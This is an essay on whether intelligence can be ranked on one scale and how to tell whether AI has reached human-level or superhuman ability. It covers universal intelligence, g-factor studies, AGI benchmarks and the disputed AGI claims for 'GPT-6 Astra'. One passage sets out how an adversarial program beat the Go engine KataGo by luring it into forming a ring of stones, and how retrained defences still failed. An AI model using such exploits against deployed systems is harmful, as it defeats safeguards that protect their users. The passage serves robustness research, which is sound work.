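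Two researchers did try to combine all goals and environments into a single score. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed many definitions of intelligence and concluded that most of them come down to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far.
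- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that the total reward is never more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on an idealised computer called the reference machine.
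- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight on that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 20-bit environment counts about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

On this scale, the chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a very basic program that keeps track of which actions have earned rewards, because the basic program can learn something in almost any environment and Deep Blue can only play chess. The ideal agent that Genewein and colleagues call Universal AI ranks at the top. Legg and Hutter weren't sure where humans would rank, but thought they might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

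Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, you would have to run all the shorter programs and see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and no general method can identify all of those. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives as the reason the measure is incomputable. At best, researchers can test an agent on a sample of environments. Legg and a colleague developed an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

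The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. Switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a change of 20 bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's score. For any rule that a computer could follow, such as "always press the left button", they showed how to choose a machine that gives most of the weight to a world where an agent loses all future reward as soon as it breaks the rule. An agent that always presses left then scores close to the maximum. The ideal agent from the top of the original scale can score close to the minimum under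 an unlucky choice of machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model Y therefore exists even for this carefully built scale, though some versions of it are very contrived.

One possible solution, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributes to Legg and Hutter, is to use the reference machine with the fewest internal states. That would settle which scale to use, but the scale might still put very little weight on anything people care about. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. A hospital is presumably one of the more complex environments, so running one well would hardly affect the score.

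Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across *all* the environments a computer could simulate. Whenever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one choice and punishes the other. A superintelligence would do worse than a toddler in an environment that rewarded only what the toddler happened to do. The dominance reply can therefore hold only for a limited set of tasks.

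### Do generalists have to lose to specialists?

Kelly could accept all this and still deny that any AI will dominate people on a realistic list, because he believes in trade-offs. He argues that an AI built to do everything will always perform worse than specialised agents at their own jobs.

Even if intelligence is not one scale, a superintelligence only has to outperform people. A general AI could lose every game to the chess program Stockfish and still beat the world champion. It could also run Stockfish whenever someone wanted a game, and so play exactly as well.

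Trade-offs between abilities are tightest when resources are fixed. A student with ten free hours a week has to choose between the piano and chess, but an AI company can buy more computers. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as several million human brains. This doesn't guarantee that the AI running there will think well, but its operators could divide the data centre's resources among thousands of abilities and still devote far more to each than a brain can.

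Specialists can also be bad at adapting to new problems. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. General ability may be what makes someone good at a job where the problems keep changing.

The no-free-lunch theorems, proved in the 1990s mostly by David Wolpert and William Macready, seem to be the mathematical results closest to Kelly's claim. Majumdar uses results of this kind to argue against the idea that an AGI could learn any task from data.

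A card game illustrates the no-free-lunch theorems. Four cards lie face down, each either red or black, and a player turns over three and guesses the fourth. If all sixteen arrangements are equally likely, seeing the first three cards doesn't help the player guess the last one. Every strategy is right half the time on average, so a genius does no better than someone who always says "red". The theorems extend this to learning and search in general. If every possible problem counts equally, all methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen.

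But almost all of those possible problems are noise. You can compress fewer than one in 500 long strings of bits by ten bits or more, because there are too few shorter descriptions. The problems people care about are full of patterns. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and a drug that works in one patient often works in the next. A learner that exploits these patterns can beat one that doesn't across a wide range of real tasks. Legg and Hutter's formula accounts for this by giving simpler environments more weight, which is why agents get different scores on it.

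The theorems also apply to people, so if they showed that no AI could be a better learner than a human, they would also show that no human could be a better learner than a worm. They do rule out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, but an AI could surpass us without being one.

### Do high scores go together?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which would not happen if minds got better at one thing only by getting worse at another. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a general ability, which he called *g*, explained it. Psychologists measure *g* by finding the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most difference between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences.

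Krakauer, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the same method to AI models. He had complete results for 19 models on five tests covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the differences in their scores. Newer models are better at nearly everything, which inflates this figure, but the factor still accounted for 77% after he removed the trend over time.

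Larger samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for about 66%.

Krakauer thinks the general factor is now weakening as models specialise. On four of his tests, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason step by step began to appear. But the later group contains only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

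He also looked for trade-offs hidden beneath the general factor. After he subtracted it, the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five tests have almost equal weight in the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, so the result is little evidence for Kelly. Competition mathematics and advanced science were still positively correlated after the subtraction, as were school mathematics and coding, so there may be at least two separate kinds of ability.

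These results count against Kelly's view of trade-offs. AI companies have so far improved many abilities at once. They may still have to choose between abilities at any fixed amount of computing power, but the amount they have has kept growing. The results also explain why it can be useful to combine scores from many tests into one number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

But a common factor doesn't prove that a single ability causes all the scores. Another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, argued in 1916 that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. AI models also learn from much the same text, which could make their scores rise together. And the tests may be too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own result partly as a sign that many popular tests measure the same thing.

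A common factor among AIs describes how they differ from each other, so it doesn't put them on the same scale as people, either. The fastest horses might also be the best jumpers, and the fastest cars might also have the best brakes, but neither fact would help you decide whether a car is better than a horse. The factor also misses any weakness that all the models share, so it could account for almost all the variation in the models' scores even if they all lacked an ability that every child has. For example, if no AI model could learn on the job, they would all score zero on a test of it, and a test on which every model gets the same score has no effect on the factor.

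### What "smarter" can mean

The many-dimensions argument rules out several common ways of talking about AI. "A thousand times smarter than Einstein" has no clear meaning, because even when one mind dominates another, we know only which is ahead, not by how much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it has a scale to grow on. We also can't call an uneven system like System B more or less smart than people without saying which abilities count most.

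An AI could still beat the best people at all, or nearly all, of the tasks on a stated list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call any such list anthropocentric, since it would favour what humans value and leave out abilities like sensing electric fields in water. That would be a serious fault in a measure of intelligence in general, but it matters much less for judging whether machines will surpass us at the things we do, because those are what the list should contain.

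Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any AI will beat us at virtually all of them. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. They could be right, but a different architecture only gives us reason to expect a different *pattern* of abilities. System A also has a different pattern, leading by 15 points in mathematics and only two in learning new skills, but it still outperforms people in every area.

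An uneven pattern of abilities could make superintelligence harder to see coming. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that we might be caught off guard if we expect AI to act just like us before it surpasses us. By the time an AI's weakest ability matched a typical adult's, many of its other abilities could already be far beyond those of the best people.

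Kelly himself wrote in 2017 that "no one entity will do all we do better". This is a clear prediction about what machines will be able to do, and it could turn out to be wrong. If comparing a machine's abilities with ours were meaningless, the prediction would be meaningless too.

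## What would show that human-level general AI has arrived, and has it?

To count as an AGI, a machine has to match a typical capable adult at nearly everything, but it doesn't have to outperform anyone. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, both said that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, had reached this level.

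The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on general AI, replied within days in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It complained that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, but conceded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Researchers have proposed many, including the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

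Most of the evidence people cite comes from four kinds of test, which measure conversation, human mental abilities, the learning of unfamiliar tasks, and paid work.

### Conversation

Alan Turing proposed the oldest test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person.

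In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this three-party version with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. They analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. They tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. In some games, they told the model little more than to convince the interrogator that it was human. In others, they also gave it the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

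| System | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win about half its games. With the persona, Llama won about as often as the human players, with no statistically significant difference, and GPT-4.5 won more often than they did. Random guessing by the interrogators would also have produced a 50% win rate, but they usually identified ELIZA as the machine, so they weren't just guessing.

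A Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), had a similar result, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges correctly identified the human in 17 of 36 games, were wrong in 16 and were undecided in three. This met the researchers' preregistered standard for passing. But with so few games, judges might still be able to identify the human almost two times in three.

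So machines have passed Turing's test, at least in short chats. But Jones and Bergen's results show why this is weak evidence of AGI. GPT-4o fooled no more people than ELIZA, even though GPT-4o can write software and translate between dozens of languages, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's words into questions. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making it better at mathematics or planning. The test seems to measure how well a machine imitates a person, which depends only partly on its other abilities.

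The interrogators also made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged a witness to be human because it lacked knowledge that any AI would have. A machine with more knowledge than people therefore has to hide it to pass. Turing meant interrogators to ask about almost every field of human activity, and an expert with a whole afternoon might still be able to identify today's models.

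### A battery of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose assessing machines as psychologists assess people, with separate tests for different abilities. The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together in people. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system earns all ten points for an ability if it matches a well-educated adult.

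| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

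GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, mostly through gains in mathematics, reasoning, hearing, vision and writing. It gained nothing in long-term memory or speed. It scored zero for storing memories, which requires tasks such as recalling the gist of a story after a delay, or remembering a user's correction and applying it unprompted from then on.

Hendrycks and colleagues' published table stops at GPT-5, which is more than a year old. Astra would very likely score higher, but no one has scored it yet, so no score supports the claim that it meets this definition. Anyone could score it by hand, because the battery specifies which skills to test rather than supplying a fixed exam.

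*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that the total can also mislead, because excellence in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero for storing memories would score 90%, the same as a system that fell slightly short of full marks in all ten, even though only the second would be much like an ordinary person. If you multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero.

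This matters less for judging whether a system is an AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100%. It matters a lot if people use the score to measure how close AI is to AGI, because going from 57% to 90% might take a year of the sort of work companies already do well, while the last 10 points might need an invention.

A big advantage of the battery over most benchmarks is that psychologists settled on the ten abilities in advance, so a company can't pass by dropping the ones its model lacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out criteria for judging claims about AGI, rates the battery highly for this reason, but also notes that covering ten kinds of ability isn't the same as coping with unfamiliar conditions.

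### Learning unfamiliar tasks

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test directly for human-level general AI. ARC Prize, which runs them, counts a system as AGI if it can learn anything people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of static puzzles. The system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

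ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions. The player has to press buttons to see what happens, work out the rules, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it hadn't selected for skill at puzzles, and reports that people can solve all of them. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

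ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that in September the same Astra model scored 62.7% on a set of games with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it keeps from one move to the next.

A model like Astra reasons at length in private before each move. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards that reasoning by the next move and keeps only what the model wrote in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness retains the private reasoning, and when the conversation gets too long, the software condenses it instead of cutting it off.

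| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's reasoning effort made little difference to its score with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 34 points higher than it did on the Standard harness at maximum effort. This suggests that Astra's main difficulty on the Standard harness was retaining what it had already worked out. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) with the Provider Adapter and finished more than three times as fast.

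OpenAI had reported this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before it released Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes. No leading model had got past the first level of one game on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web made the same comparison, then corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, because only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still an eightfold improvement.

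ARC Prize says a future AGI ought to solve the games on the Standard harness, which gives the model all the information it needs. But the human players kept their memories between moves, and most would surely have done worse with only a notepad. The Provider Adapter therefore seems to me fairer for comparing models with people, and the Standard harness fairer for comparing models with each other.

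Astra also learned from very little experience. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, so if anything it overstates human efficiency. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games.

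Astra was much less cost-efficient. Its best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for almost 1,500 human attempts at the roughly $12.78 per game attempted that ARC Prize paid its human players.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which much of life lacks. For example, someone who starts a new job has to learn which of their boss's instructions to take literally, and the job has no set point at which they have succeeded.

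### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the most direct test is to give a model some work and see whether a customer would accept the result.

OpenAI's own GDPval, from September 2025, does this with tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the best model's work as good as the human's or better in just under half of cases. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which consists of whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them.

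Both launch results are a year older than Astra, so we can't tell from them how it would do. I find the gap between them more informative than either number. Part of the gap comes from the subject matter, since many of the freelance projects involve video, animation or 3D design. But in GDPval the model also gets a defined task with the materials attached. A freelance client wants a finished product whose parts all work together, so a model can be good at half of the pieces of a job and still almost never deliver the whole job.

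The AGI Society lists OpenAI's more recent figures for Astra. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software through the screen as a person would. It also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said computer use was perhaps Astra's biggest advance. Until now, engineers have had to write a connector for each program they wanted an AI to use, but a model that can work the mouse and keyboard can use any program that people can.

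It is hard to tell from these scores whether AGI has arrived, because there are no human scores to compare them with, and an office worker would fail some of the tasks too. Astra is above typical office workers if they would score 60% on OSWorld 2.0, but well below them if they would score 95%. Still, Astra fails a lot of tasks of this kind, which makes it hard to argue that it outperforms people at *most* economically valuable work.

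### The claims that AGI has arrived

The most careful case that AGI has arrived appeared in February 2026, seven months before Astra. In a comment in *Nature*, Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued that existing language models were already AGI. They used a familiar definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

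Their main argument is about fairness. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge their intelligence by what they say and do, and we should judge machines in the same way. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

- At the *Turing-test* tier, a system can hold an adequate conversation and has basic literacy.
- At the *expert* tier, it wins gold medals at olympiads and solves PhD-level problems in several fields.
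- At the *superhuman* tier, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say the leading models have reached the first two tiers. Hardly any humans reach the third, so a machine shouldn't have to reach it to count as human-level. They think many sceptics confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and I agree. General intelligence doesn't require knowing everything or never making a mistake, since we don't expect either of humans.

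Brockman's claim was looser. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He told Stratechery that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. This is closer to a prediction about how people will use the term "AGI" than to a finding about Astra.

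Huang was blunter. He wrote "AGI has arrived" on X and promised 400,000 more AI chips in the same post, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). His company, Nvidia, makes the chips that OpenAI trained Astra on, so he has an obvious interest in the claim. He had already made it in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, and if he was right then, AGI arrived before Astra.

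### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had given fuller objections in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an earlier reply to Chen and colleagues that he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. The reply doesn't discuss Astra, but it argues that benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions, and that companies train their models to do well on them. A high score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will cope when conditions change.

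They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could then do so with new photographs. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. In a more recent study, language models and human evaluators often gave news sources the same reliability rating but reached it by different processes. When the evidence was thin, the people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still gave a confident answer.

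I think the pigeons show that how a system works matters for AGI because it helps us predict what the system will do on the next task. A pigeon that recognises people in photographs won't be able to tell what they are feeling. But if a machine kept succeeding on tasks that were new to it, we could no longer expect it to fail just because it worked differently from us. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the objection somewhat, since the games were unfamiliar and the people who tried them had no head start.

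Quattrociocchi and colleagues also use economic evidence. They cite studies from 2023 which found that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, and a forecast that it would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years. The studies are too old to be strong evidence about current models, and the forecast concerns the effects of adopting AI, not what AI can do.

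In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. He imagined a gigantic table that listed a good reply to every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its answers there would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concluded that what we know about how a computer came to produce its answers is also relevant evidence.

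Maudlin may well be right about the word "intelligence", but most definitions of AGI require only that a system can do certain tasks. The lookup table would meet those definitions and could also do people's jobs.

Daniel Story found what looks like an inconsistency in the *Nature* comment. Chen and colleagues use the tasks humans can do as their standard for AGI, but they dismiss it as bias towards humans when critics say that some of those tasks need a body.

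Their reply about learning has a similar weakness. Critics say that language models need vastly more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but when work changes every few months, how good you are at it depends largely on how quickly you learn, so a slow learner will always be behind.

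Sceptics can set the bar too high as well. Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus pointed to the ten tasks again when he answered Huang. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI. Marcus and Brundage say the tasks come partly from a test of whether AI can match *leading* humans, so failing them wouldn't show that a system was below an ordinary adult. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, uses a much better standard for this purpose, a well-educated adult.

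### The missing abilities

Critics of the claims return again and again to lasting learning, reliability and physical skill.

Bostrom has said that today's AI is always on its first day on the job. A new employee may know less than Astra at first, but six months later they know which customers always pay late, which spreadsheet is wrong and why the last attempt to fix it failed. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories is the clearest measurement of this weakness, but it dates from 2025.

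Brockman doesn't think the problem is fundamental. Models now write notes and read them later. He told Stratechery that this "scratchpad" approach has gone much further than anyone had reason to expect. He also said it doesn't matter whether a memory sits in a file or inside the model, as long as the system adapts to you. He could be right in principle, since the usual definitions of AGI don't specify how a system has to remember.

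ARC-AGI-3 gives a rough measure of how well notes can substitute for memory. On the Standard harness, Astra took remarkably good notes, even inventing an algebraic shorthand to track objects and plans. But at maximum effort, it scored 36 points lower with those notes alone than when its reasoning carried over. So in September 2026, notes were a useful but incomplete substitute for memory, even within a single game. The experiment did not test learning that builds up over months, because each game was a fresh start.

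Notes can also hurt a model's performance. Brockman said OpenAI had spent much of the year writing instructions to teach its models how the company does things, and that many of those instructions now make Astra perform worse. He takes this as a sign that Astra is better at finding its own approach. It also shows that somebody has to notice when notes are out of date, which experienced employees do without being asked.

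Long tasks require reliability because small chances of failure multiply. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Astra succeeds at 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, so it would complete five such tasks in a row about one time in five if its failures were independent. People also make many mistakes, but they often catch them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current models depend on people to set up their tasks, check the results and correct the errors. Researchers track progress on long tasks with time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate.

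Most definitions of AGI leave out physical skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, from their initial list of 16. Chen and colleagues defend this choice with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice and was no less intelligent for it. I think they are right that intelligence doesn't require physical ability. But an AI could meet such a definition and still be unable to do all human work, because jobs such as plumbing require physical skill.

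Some robots and driverless cars do certain physical tasks well, but they are separate systems, so their skills don't make Astra more general. The AGI Society makes the same point about mathematics. Days after the September claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, which other mathematicians still had to check. The proof came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it, so it doesn't count as something Astra can do on its own.

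### Which definitions does AI meet?

| Definition of AGI | Has it arrived? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: can discuss almost any subject | Yes, years ago | The first large language models could do this |
| Turing's test | Yes, in 2025 | Interrogators couldn't pick out the human in five-minute chats |
| Chen and colleagues: broad and deep competence, judged as we judge people | Yes, by early 2026 | Models converse fluently and solve expert problems in many fields |
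| Morris and colleagues: median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Arguably | Astra is strong in many fields, but nobody has tested it on most tasks |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | No | Astra has shown this only in small games with fixed rules |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten abilities | Not shown | GPT-5 scored 57%, and Astra has no published score |
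| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most valuable work | Not shown | Astra still fails many tests of practical computer work |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten difficult tasks | Undecided | The bet runs until the end of 2027 |

That leaves the definition of AGI as a single system that does nearly all the cognitive tasks people do, about as well as a typical capable adult. By that standard, I think AGI probably still hasn't arrived, mainly because systems fall short at learning on the job and retaining what they learn. Although that is only one task out of hundreds, people rely on it in most of the others, so a system that fails at it would do worse at those too. An accountant, a nurse and a project manager all do their jobs partly with what they picked up last month.

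A direct test would be to put Astra and some ordinary new recruits in the same office job for six months, give them the same corrections, and compare their work after the first month and after the sixth. If Astra kept up with the recruits in many different jobs, I would change my answer to yes.

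## What would show that an AI is superhuman, and what has been shown?

A six-month trial beside new recruits could show that an AI had reached human level, but not how far past it the AI had gone. Ordinary tests have the same limit. The people who write a test have to know the answers, so a machine can at best match their answers. If two systems both score 100%, one may have barely managed it while the other did so easily, and their scores don't show the difference.

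Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If the examiners got three answers out of 100 wrong, a system that is always right will score 97%, while one that makes the same three mistakes will score 100%. Similarly, experts judging essays or business plans may not recognise one that is better than any they could have written.

### Evidence without a ceiling

Five kinds of evidence get round this problem, because nobody has to know the right answer beforehand:

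- *Contests.* Two players compete under fixed rules. A spectator can see who won without understanding the moves.
- *Checkable answers to open problems.* Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If you can't open a safe, you can still tell when somebody else has opened it.
- *Forecasts.* A forecaster gives probabilities for future events, and the events decide how good the forecasts were.
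- *Measured effects.* Researchers assign people at random to an AI, a human expert or neither, then measure what changes, such as how many patients recover.
- *Contradictions.* Even when nobody knows the right answer, two answers that contradict each other can't both be right.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes tests that look for contradictions in AI systems' outputs. A strong chess program gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules, and GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. Such checks can prove that a system has made a mistake, but they can't prove that it is superhuman, because a system can be consistent and still be wrong.

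### Chess and Go

Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings, which they gain by winning and lose by losing. The ratings predict results. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, and a draw counts as half a point, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76%, a lead of 400 predicts 91%, and a lead of 800 predicts 99%.

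Chess ratings have no upper limit. Once a program beats the world champion every time, more games against him can't measure further improvement, but games between a better program and the old one can. If the better program scores 91%, its rating is 400 points higher. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest rating any person has reached, and lists of chess programs rate the best at around 3600. The programs on those lists mostly play one another, so their ratings may not be exactly comparable with human ratings, but a gap of 700 points would mean Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against the best program.

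Elo ratings place players on a single scale of strength, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C. This assumption failed in Go. Programs had been stronger than the best human players since about 2016, and the free program KataGo was among the strongest. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late.

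People can copy the trick, though it would not work against a professional player. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without computer help during play.

The weakness has been hard to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by much of the same team, tested three defences: training Go programs on positions of this kind, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the attacks already known to the team, but newly trained attackers beat all three defences.

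KataGo is therefore superhuman against opponents who play normal Go, but worse than an amateur against someone who knows the trick. How much this matters depends on whether anyone is looking for weaknesses. Criminals will look for them in a program that screens bank transfers for fraud, and they need to find only one trick that works, whereas a program that designs bridges has no opponent. People might also have blind spots like KataGo's that we have never found, since nobody has been able to test a human champion in the same way, by playing millions of games against an unchanging copy of his brain.

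### The Erdős problems

Researchers increasingly check mathematical proofs with Lean, a programming language in which software can verify each logical step. A mathematician can therefore accept a proof without trusting the person or machine that wrote it.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and AI companies have been keen to announce solutions. These announcements vary greatly in importance, because some of the problems are central to whole fields, while others were easy but had never attracted much attention. The research institute Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, to pick the most interesting and difficult ones that were still open in August 2026. He chose 68 out of 652. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a person who solved any of the 68 could expect to publish it in a high-level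 journal.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all the attempts, including the official run, Astra solved five problems.

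| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, so the official score partly reflects the budget. It also reflects how much work it takes to write proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite.

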